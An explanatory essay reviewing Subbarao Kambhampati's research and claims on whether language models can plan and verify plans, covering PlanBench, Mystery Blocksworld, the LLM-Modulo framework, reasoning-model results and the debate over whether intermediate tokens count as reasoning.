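# Subbarao Kambhampati on language-model reasoning, planning and AI risk

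## Kambhampati's position: language models propose, external verifiers check

Subbarao Kambhampati is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University. He has spent most of his career on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs to work out a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Since 2022 his group has also tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. He argues that they retrieve plausible answers instead of reasoning their way to correct ones. He thinks they are a good source of ideas, but that something else has to check the ideas. Other researchers dispute his views on whether language models can plan and check plans, whether the text that newer models write before an answer counts as reasoning, and how much danger advanced AI poses.

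Much of his earlier work concerned "human-aware" AI, systems that work alongside people and can explain their actions. One of his group's methods explains a plan by pointing out where the person's understanding of the task differs from the machine's. From 2016 to 2018 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scientific society. ASU News' *ASU professor*, an interview from the middle of that term, also lists him as a trustee of the Partnership on AI, where companies such as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft meant to agree on good practice and ethics guidelines.

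### A planning problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a domain, which lists the available actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Planning programs usually read all this in a formal notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent can carry out from the starting state to reach the goal. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a study from Kambhampati's group, points out that nothing in such a problem is hidden or left to chance, so the planner only needs to reason from the facts it is given.

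Blocksworld is the standard test domain. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and it has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, and stack a block on another. It can take hold of a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, which means that nothing sits on top of it. Suppose that block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

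1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

This is harder than it looks, because the goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a planner that completes either part before starting the other will have to undo its own work. If it first puts A on B, it must take A off again before the hand can lift B onto C. If it first puts B on C while C is still on A, then A is at the bottom of the pile and both other blocks must come off. The plan that works interleaves the two parts by taking C off A, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

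In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, a talk from April 2024, Kambhampati used a three-block problem of the kind planning researchers call the Sussman anomaly as his example of a task on which otherwise impressive models fail. He later showed a trick version in *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, his tutorial at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, adding the condition that block C must not move, which makes the goal impossible. OpenAI's GPT-4o offered solutions anyway, and Kambhampati labelled its errors according to whether the model had made up the specification, the physics or the goal.

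### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati starts from the prediction task to explain why a program that writes fluent essays can fail at a problem with three blocks. A language model estimates the probability of the next word given all the words before it, Pr(Wₙ | W₁…Wₙ₋₁). In principle, one could do this by counting how often each word follows each possible run of text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 3,000 words of context, the table of counts would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, nearly all of them empty. A model with 175 billion parameters is tiny by comparison. It compresses the table into a function, and the compression forces it to treat similar sequences alike, so it can continue a text that nobody has written before.

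Kambhampati calls what language models do approximate retrieval. A database returns records that exactly match a query, and a search engine returns existing records that resemble it. A language model generates a likely completion, which may not match any stored record. The completion tends to have the right style, because style is a property of a whole body of text and a model can learn it from the distribution. But whether a plan works depends on the details of that plan, so resembling other plans doesn't guarantee success.

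Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, puts the same idea in psychological terms, describing the models as "giant non-veridical memories akin to an external System 1". System 1 is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, unreflective judgement. Planning seems to need System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

The main statement of his position, *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning...* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), also makes an argument from computing time. A model spends a constant amount of time on each token, the word or piece of a word that it outputs. No algorithm can settle in every case whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic, yet a model asked this question answers yes or no as quickly as it answers an easy one, so it can't have worked the answer out.

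This argument is hard to fault for one-word answers. It is much weaker against a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, because the model can then use more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection in a footnote, replying that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That is true, but it doesn't show that the changed system fails to reason. By October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's own group still called the older models "approximate retrievers" but described OpenAI's o1, which produces a long private text before its answer, as an "approximate reasoner".

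His description of language models as "n-gram models on steroids" (an n-gram model predicts a word from the n−1 words before it) also leaves open how they make their predictions, because it specifies only their inputs and outputs. A model might predict the next line of a Blocksworld plan by recalling similar plans or by keeping track of where the blocks are. Kambhampati himself told his tutorial audience that the big unresolved question was how far the models have a robust internal model of the world. Approximate retrieval is therefore best read as an empirical hypothesis. His main evidence for it comes from tests that rename the actions and objects in a problem while leaving its logic unchanged.

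### Knowing about a domain and assembling a plan

By 2024 many papers had reported that language models could plan. Kambhampati and colleagues think most of them failed to distinguish two things that planning requires. One is knowledge of the domain, including which actions exist, what they need and do, and what the usual recipes are. The other is the ability to assemble that knowledge into an executable plan, in which no step interferes with another. Language models are good at supplying the knowledge. A model asked for a wedding plan returns a sensible list, and because nobody executes the list as written, its gaps go unnoticed. Buyers of guidebooks that sellers had generated with language models ran into trouble because they did try to follow them.

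In the three-block problem, a model may know all four actions and the rule of thumb of building a tower from the bottom, but it still has to notice that A must be free before B goes onto C. The group tested how much of the difficulty comes from such interactions by marking GPT-4's plans leniently. One relaxed rule ignores everything that an action makes false. Under that rule, B stays "clear" even with A on top of it, so the three-block problem splits into two independent tasks. GPT-4's scores improved under the relaxed rules, as the distinction predicts. But about a quarter of its plans failed to reach the goal even when the marking also ignored preconditions, so interactions between steps can't have been the only problem.

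The distinction connects to two older themes in his work. In *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses* (2007), Kambhampati complained that planning research assumed a complete description of the domain, when in many applications the first bottleneck is getting any description at all. He called for planners that could work with incomplete models. His 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, "Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge", drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell, as when they recognise a face. Machine learning had succeeded on such tacit tasks, but Kambhampati complained that researchers had gone on to refuse explicit knowledge even where people could readily give it. Among other cases, he cited a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when its designers could have supplied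 the puzzle's simple rules.

Language models ease both complaints. Their training text contains much of what people have explained to each other, so a planner can now get actions, effects and recipes from them on request, provided that someone deals with the errors. Kambhampati and colleagues ask how one would plan with the help of "some doddering know-it-all", and propose a design they call LLM-Modulo.

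### How LLM-Modulo works

LLM-Modulo is a loop in which a language model generates candidate plans and a set of external critics tests them. In the earlier three-block problem, the model might first propose to unstack C, put C down, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B and stack B on C.

The candidate plan then goes to the critics. Some need it in a particular notation, so a reformatting step, often done by the language model again, first turns the English sentences into PDDL actions. Hard critics check correctness. For PDDL problems, the hard critic can be VAL, an existing program that tests each action's preconditions in order. Here it stops at the fifth action, because A is on B and the hand can't pick B up. Soft critics assess things like style or a user's unstated preferences, and might flag a plan that moves blocks unnecessarily.

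A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be as minimal as "try again", or it can identify one error, list every error, or suggest a repair. The model produces another candidate, perhaps the six-action plan given earlier, and the critics check it in turn. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a candidate or after a set number of rounds.

Kambhampati keeps people out of this inner loop because a person who repeatedly prompts a model until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer through hints. He compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

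Every plan the system outputs is correct under the stated model of the domain, because a sound verifier accepts only such plans. This guarantee doesn't depend on the language model. The system does rely on the language model to propose a correct plan, since the critics can only choose among the candidates they receive. If the language model never proposes clearing A first, the loop will reject plans until the budget runs out. Prompts that encourage more varied candidates help prevent this.

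The guarantee also covers only what the domain model specifies. If the PDDL file omits the fact that block B is too heavy for the hand, VAL will accept plans in which the hand lifts it.

Someone therefore has to write the file, and language models can help. In the process Kambhampati described in an April 2024 talk, the model drafts the PDDL for one action at a time, a syntax checker catches the formal errors, and a human expert corrects the factual ones in ordinary English. In one sample correction, the expert tells the model to drop the requirement that food be "pickup-able" before anyone can heat it. The expert does this work once per domain, and the verifier can then check any number of plans. Language models can also help a user fill in an incomplete request and can act as soft critics, but they are not reliable enough to act as hard critics. When Kambhampati's group asked GPT-4V, a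 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to criticise videos of robot behaviour, it caught 69% of the undesirable behaviour, and only 62% of its criticisms were valid.

### What the loop achieved in 2024

Kambhampati and colleagues reported two case studies, both now dated. With VAL as the critic, the loop reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds of feedback and 70% on Logistics, a domain about moving packages between cities. It reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions and objects so that the words no longer help. Kambhampati and colleagues attributed the low score to the model generating the plans, which could rarely guess a plausible candidate plan without the familiar words.

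The other study used a travel-planning benchmark with constraints such as budgets and room rules. The best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 had scored 0.7%, and the loop improved on that about sixfold, but the success rate was still low. In the detailed write-up, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 with every critic switched on solved nine of 180 travel requests (5%). GPT-4-Turbo rose from 4.4% to 20.6%.

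A larger evaluation followed in November. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) ran newer models on four scheduling tasks, first with a single direct prompt and then with up to ten rounds of the loop.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
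| Multi-city trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The loop improved results in every case, but the comparison favors it. Its critics were the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so it had up to ten tries at passing that code, while the direct prompt had one. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to write those critics, although GPT-4-Turbo could write them from a description, and its versions worked as well as the originals after small fixes. Passing the critics also did not always guarantee that a plan met the task's goal. In the meeting problems, the goal was to see as many friends as possible, but the only critic beyond the format check tested whether each meeting was feasible, so a plan with too few meetings could pass.

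The scores were limited mostly by the supply of good candidates. On the hardest trips, with ten cities, Claude went from 8 correct answers out of 200 to 15. In calendar scheduling with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, feedback that named only the first error worked about as well as feedback that listed every error, though just saying "this doesn't work" did worse. Asking for several candidates in each round helped far more, raising the final score from 61.6% to 87.4%. These results fit the theory fairly well, and they imply that a better generator should help more than more detailed feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues did get further gains when they used o1 models, which they describe as much better but still fallible generators.

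### The cheaper planner, and the relatives in mathematics

An obvious objection is that anyone who has a PDDL file for the verifier could give it to a conventional planner and leave out the language model. Fast Downward, one such planner, solved all 600 of the group's standard Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each. OpenAI's o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem and still made mistakes.

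Kambhampati and colleagues raise this themselves and concede that, where a conventional planner applies, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient. They reply that it applies to few problems. A planner can handle only what its input language can express, and users have to find out for themselves whether their problem qualifies. A language model will propose something for any request, and separate critics can then each check the part it covers. They compare this with NASA mission planning, in which the various human and automated reviewers can at best state that they have no objection to a plan. They also prefer verifiers to designs in which the language model only translates a problem into PDDL for a solver, because such designs inherit all the solver's restrictions.

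The reply seems right to me only in part.

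## Whether language models can plan and check their own plans

Kambhampati pairs language models with external critics because he thinks the models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. His slogan "LLMs can't plan" combines three claims that need separate evidence. The accuracy claim is that models solve few planning problems. The guarantee claim is that a model's answer gives no assurance that the particular plan works, however accurate the model is on average. The retrieval claim is that models retrieve plans that resemble their training text instead of working them out from the rules. A model that solved 99% of problems would refute the accuracy claim but not the guarantee claim. A low score wouldn't establish the retrieval claim, since a model that reasoned poorly would also score badly.

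### The early scores

Kambhampati's group built *PlanBench* (2022) to test models on formal planning problems and mark the answers automatically. Its most used set has 600 Blocksworld problems, which involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. Each prompt gives the rules, the starting state and the goal.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. On Logistics, it solved 14% with a worked example in the prompt and 7.5% without one. The figure Kambhampati quoted most often was its average across all the domains, about 12%, which includes two renamed versions of Blocksworld on which GPT-4 scored close to zero. Training GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems raised its score from 1% to only about 20%. People did much better on Blocksworld,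 though 11 of 50 participants failed.

Scores on the ordinary version then rose slowly, and Claude 3 Opus reached 59.3% in 2024 without a worked example. The accuracy claim was therefore true of the models of the time, but by a smaller margin each year. The argument that models relied on retrieval rested on how they performed when the group changed the words.

### The same problem under other names

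In Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A block that was clear now has "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and instead of sitting on A, block C "craves" A. The three-block problem from earlier now asks for a state in which A craves B and B craves C, and its solution looks like this:

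| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Put down C | Succumb C |
| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt gives every rule in the new words. To "feast" C from A, for example, C must "crave" A, C must have "province", and there must be "harmony". A conventional planner solves both versions equally well because it uses only the listed preconditions and effects. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the problems in the original wording and 0% in the new wording. GPT-4 solved one problem in 600 in the new wording.

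Words like "attack" and "feast" have misleading associations, so the group also tried random strings, and GPT-4 solved none of those problems without an example. A more serious objection is that familiar words might help a genuine reasoner keep track of its work, in which case a drop in score doesn't prove that there was no reasoning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a control that partly answers this objection. The group gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the mystery words back to the ordinary ones. Language models translate well, so GPT-4 could have translated the problem, solved it as often as it solved ordinary Blocksworld and translated the plan back, but it reached only 10%. GPT-4 had the separate skills and mostly failed to combine them, which is better evidence for the retrieval claim than the drop alone.

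### GPT-4 as its own critic

Many researchers hoped that a model could repair its bad plans by criticising them, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati replied that this difference in computational difficulty is irrelevant to a system that retrieves its answers. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested self-criticism on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a lot of search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once, and these networks had 24 connections on average.

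GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 networks correctly at the first attempt. Kambhampati's group then had it judge each of its own colourings and try again using its own comments, for up to 15 rounds. The score fell to 1 in 100. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks, but it recognised none of them as correct. In 39 cases it objected to pairs of points that weren't connected and then moved on to a worse answer. In the other case, the correct colouring happened to come last. When a simple program judged the colourings instead, the score rose to nearly 40%. GPT-4 did just as well without feedback when it gave 15 separate answers and the program picked out any correct one.

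*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to planning and to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The last column below gives the score when an external checker reported the first error in each answer.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
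| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

Kambhampati's summaries tend to leave out Blocksworld, where GPT-4's self-critique helped. GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15% of correct Blocksworld plans, compared with about 96% of correct colourings. It reached 87% on Blocksworld when the checker identified the first error, but only 60% when the checker just reported that the plan was wrong. So the claim that "LLMs can't self-verify" was too strong even for GPT-4, although an external checker always did better.

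### Prompts that were meant to teach planning

Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model worked examples with their intermediate steps, in the hope that it will learn the procedure. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested it on an especially easy kind of Blocksworld problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The examples had two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20.

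GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without help. Adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score to 5%, and a general demonstration of how preconditions and effects work raised it to 6.9%. Examples written for exactly this kind of problem raised it to 59.3%, but accuracy still fell sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. The group concluded that the model was matching patterns in the examples and had not learned the procedure.

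One prompt taught a method for solving any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then rebuilding. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with it, not far below its score with the narrow prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it (37.1%) than with the narrow one (24.5%). The models could evidently use fairly general advice, but they couldn't carry it through on longer problems. The group found the same thing in arithmetic, where GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on any of the 118 possible single steps but failed on long expressions made up of those steps.

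ReAct is a popular way of building agents in which the model alternates written "thoughts" with actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested variations of its prompts in a text game about household chores. GPT-4 completed 23.3% of the chores with the standard prompt, 43.3% when the example thoughts all came at the start, and 36.6% when a stock phrase with no information about the task replaced them. The thoughts therefore seem to have helped GPT-4 little. But Claude 3 Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase, so their content did matter for that model. Success also fell steeply when the examples came from a different chore, even though the chores share the same actions, as the retrieval claim predicts.

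Outside researchers have since found much the same in models of that generation. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions on 50 planning tasks. Neither self-critique nor ReAct-style agents clearly improved the results, and the models recognised an impossible task in only 8.9% of attempts. The study deliberately left out reasoning models, so it confirms Kambhampati's early results but doesn't test whether they still apply.

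### A fixed amount of computation per token

Kambhampati argues from computing time that a language model cannot reason, even in principle, however well it scores. A model that does *c* operations per token does *cT* operations for an answer of *T* tokens, so it does only *c* for a one-token yes-or-no answer. If solving a problem properly takes more work as the problem grows, then beyond some size *c* operations are not enough and the model can only guess.

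This is correct, but it doesn't explain the scores on PlanBench. A model with 175 billion parameters does hundreds of billions of operations per token. Blocksworld problems can be solved with the easy method that the group taught in its prompts, which produces plans at most twice as long as the shortest ones. The method chooses each action from the current positions of the blocks, and with five blocks this takes very little computation. GPT-4 had more than enough computation for these problems but had not learned to use it.

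A reasoning model produces text, called intermediate tokens, before its answer, so *T* is no longer fixed and the model can build on partial results it has written down. In his 2024 tutorial, Kambhampati dismissed the idea that asking a model to "pause" would change anything. He was right about a pause of fixed length, which only raises *T* to a larger constant. But his group found that o1-preview wrote more hidden tokens on Mystery Blocksworld problems with longer solutions, until it seemed to reach a cap.

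With any cap, some problems can't be solved. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The worst cases probably take exponentially long. But a conventional planner with a time limit would also fail on them, and that wouldn't show that it was retrieving its answers.

### o1 on PlanBench

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week Kambhampati's group had spent $1,897.55 testing it and the smaller o1-mini. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the renamed "Mystery" versions and 37.3% of a new version that used random strings as names, on which earlier models had scored zero. Valmeekam and colleagues later tested it on Logistics, where it solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the renamed ones.

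The accuracy claim was thus no longer true of short, ordinary problems, but it still held for longer ones. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. It also cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o.

The most useful test of the guarantee claim used 100 problems with impossible goals. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. In the version with random strings, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. A user relying only on the model's answers would have had trouble telling which problems could be solved.

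The results on renamed problems were some evidence against the retrieval claim. A model that depended entirely on familiar words would not solve over a third of the problems written in random strings, as o1-preview did. Familiar words still helped o1-preview, which took almost three times as long on a problem in random strings as on an ordinary one.

### Newer models against the best planners

Within two years, the accuracy claim no longer held. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These were far harder than PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. They compared the models with LAMA, a standard baseline planner, and Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner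 that Corrêa and Seipp had helped to write. The table also includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model that they added in a revision.

| System | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on the ordinary tasks but solved about a quarter fewer when the names changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every planner on the ordinary tasks and solved only 6% fewer with the changed names.

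Recognizing the disguised domains and recalling what it had learned about them can't account for Gemini's result. Its intermediate tokens show that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure, but its total fell by seven tasks in those four (from 104 to 97) and by seven in the four it never identified (from 141 to 134). Corrêa and colleagues also report that in Blocksworld Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt from there. A defender of the retrieval claim could say, probably correctly, that Gemini retrieved this method from its training text. But if retrieval includes recalling a general method and carrying it out correctly on hundreds of unfamiliar blocks, the claim no longer separates retrieval from planning.

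These results don't contradict Kambhampati's claim that language models can't guarantee their plans are correct. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, and without the plan validator VAL, a user could not have told its good plans from its bad ones. Its performance was also uneven. It solved 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while the classical planner LAMA solved 34. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically took only seconds on the tasks they solved, whereas DeepSeek R1 requires over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

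Some evidence suggests that different parts of planning improve at different rates. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgments of whether an action was possible, what would follow from it and whether a plan reached its goal, but did little to improve judgments of which states could be reached. If larger models follow the same pattern, they should become decent at checking finished plans but still fail to notice when a goal is impossible, much as o1-preview did. Nobody has run this test on models like GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

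### How many steps a model can follow

"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper by a team at Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely once puzzles passed a certain complexity. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that the team had found the models' "inference horizon", the number of steps that their training enables them to follow. He thinks that newer models have extended this horizon, mostly without learning the underlying algorithms. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the Apple results were wrong. He attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

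The planning results suggest that the horizon has moved a long way. In 2024 o1-preview rarely got past 28 steps in Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, although carrying passengers one after another is repetitive. This is consistent with Kambhampati's view, since he expects the horizon to move. But his view predicts very little if the horizon can be anywhere, and he hasn't said where the next one lies. Running current models on ever larger versions of the Apple puzzles would be a straightforward test of Bubeck's reply. Bubeck himself suggested revisiting the puzzles, but gave the magazine no results.

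### The unit distance proof

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that it did so in one shot. Kambhampati often attributes the success of current systems to the ordinary software around them that checks their output, as when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses the proof checker Lean. That explanation doesn't fit this case. When asked whether Lean had verified the results, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Kambhampati did not dispute the achievement, and said "We are in wondrous times."

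In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that language models cannot "by themselves, do planning or self-verification". A research proof has many steps, and one bad step can invalidate it. A model that produces such a proof without an outside critic has either checked its own steps well or got them right without checking. Either possibility counts against the 2024 claim, at least for reasoning models.

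The guarantee claim still holds here. One success isn't enough to tell how often the same model writes convincing proofs that are wrong, so anyone who wants to rely on a proof still has to check it or trust someone who has. External checking may also have helped make the model so good. Kambhampati points out that reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and coding, where a program can often mark an answer right or wrong and developers can train on the result. His 2024 paper had similarly argued that plans that had passed external critics would make better training data than plans a model had approved itself. Using a verifier in training makes the model more likely to be right, but the verifier isn't there to reject wrong answers when someone later uses the model.

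## Whether the text before an answer is reasoning

A verifier used in training usually checks only a model's answers, which limits what anyone can conclude from the text before them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was among the first reasoning models with a public training recipe. As Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam explain in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and a set of questions whose answers a program could check, and repeated these steps:

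1. The model writes several responses to a question, each with intermediate tokens followed by a marked final answer.
2. The program checks the final answers.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the responses with correct answers more likely.

Nothing here checks the intermediate tokens. On the three-block problem, a response with muddled working and the right six actions would earn the same reward as one with sound working. DeepSeek added data and filtering to stop R1, the version it released as a finished product, from mixing languages and formats, so R1's text is readable partly by design.

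Kambhampati and his co-authors describe this training as compiling the verifier's signal into the model, which learns to produce candidates that the verifier would accept. This works only if the original model sometimes gets the answer right, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. They call the result "compiling reasoning into retrieval", though they also say it is not yet clear whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval. Their account explains where the ability comes from but leaves open what the model does when it answers, because the same rewards could also teach it to carry out a procedure.

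### What the thesis claims

Kambhampati and eight co-authors presented the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that intermediate tokens improve a model's answers but need not mean anything to a person who reads them.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that the tokens before an answer can have a readable meaning, though they suspect that it may be a coincidence, left over from human working in the training data. They also exempt tool calls, the commands that an agent sends to other software, from their argument, because the software has to be able to interpret them and the agent may not be able to undo their effects.

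One model that answers well after writing irrelevant text would be enough to prove this thesis. The demand in the title needs more support, because it depends on the assumption that the meaning of the text has little effect on the answers of models people actually use.

### Mazes with the wrong working

R1 can write dozens of pages of ordinary prose before an answer, and nobody has a mechanical way to check them. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore used small models and a task where a program can check every step. The models had to find a path through a 30-by-30-cell maze, and the intermediate tokens were records of runs of A*, a standard search algorithm.

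A* always explores the cell with the lowest total of two numbers: the steps taken from the start, *g(n)*, and an estimate of the steps remaining, *h(n)*, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance from cell *n* to the goal. Suppose the start is at (1,3) and the goal at (2,5). Moving to (1,4) gives *g* = 1 and *h* = 2, a total of 3. Moving to (0,3) gives *g* = 1 and *h* = 4, a total of 5, so A* explores (1,4) first. The record lists each cell and its two numbers when the algorithm finds the cell and again when it explores it. A checking program can replay the record and flag any illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

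The group trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. It trained some models only on mazes and their solutions, and others on mazes with the correct A* search record before each solution. For the rest, it swapped the records between mazes, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze, followed by its own correct path.

The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved. Wilson and depth-first mazes have corridors without loops, drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves, and Searchformer-style mazes have walls scattered at random.

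| Training mazes and records | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped records | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct records | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped records | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

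The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid trace, but they mostly did as well as the others or better. On the cave-like mazes, which neither Searchformer-style model had seen in training, the model trained on swapped records solved 95.4% and the one trained on correct records solved 62.1%. The model trained on swapped records also did better when the group retrained both from different starting weights.

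This proves the thesis as stated, but not that the content of the records was irrelevant. A swapped record is still a real search through some maze, so a model can learn from it which cells are neighbours and how distances work. Something in the records clearly helped, since training on solutions alone gave only 10.0%.

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, mixing the two kinds of record lowered accuracy. It was 64.7% with a quarter of the records swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped, but returned to at least its original level when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. Training on mixed records also gives a model no signal for when to rely on what it has just written, which would also produce this dip.

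An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the opposite conclusion. The group took Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the records written out in English. Training on correct records beat training on swapped ones on every type of maze, by 99.3% to 76.6% on depth-first mazes and by 53.4% to 38.1% on the cave-like ones. Training on swapped records mostly did slightly worse than training on solutions alone, without records. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main finding, because the model did much better after training on swapped records than before it. But training on solutions alone brought the same improvement, so the improvement can't be attributed to the swapped records.

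### Valid traces, reinforcement and length

For the models trained on correct records, we can also check whether a right answer comes with a valid trace. On familiar Wilson mazes, 97.7% of correct paths came with one. A search record is long, and one illegal step makes it invalid, so a model has to keep track of the maze to reach that figure, not just copy the style of a search. This is the paper's best evidence for taking traces seriously. The figure was lower, 81.1%, for the model trained and tested on Searchformer-style mazes.

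The group then trained the models with reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used, rewarding only correct paths. The Searchformer-style model's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the Wilson model, that share rose slightly, to 98.2%. Rewarding only correct answers can evidently make traces less valid, but it doesn't always.

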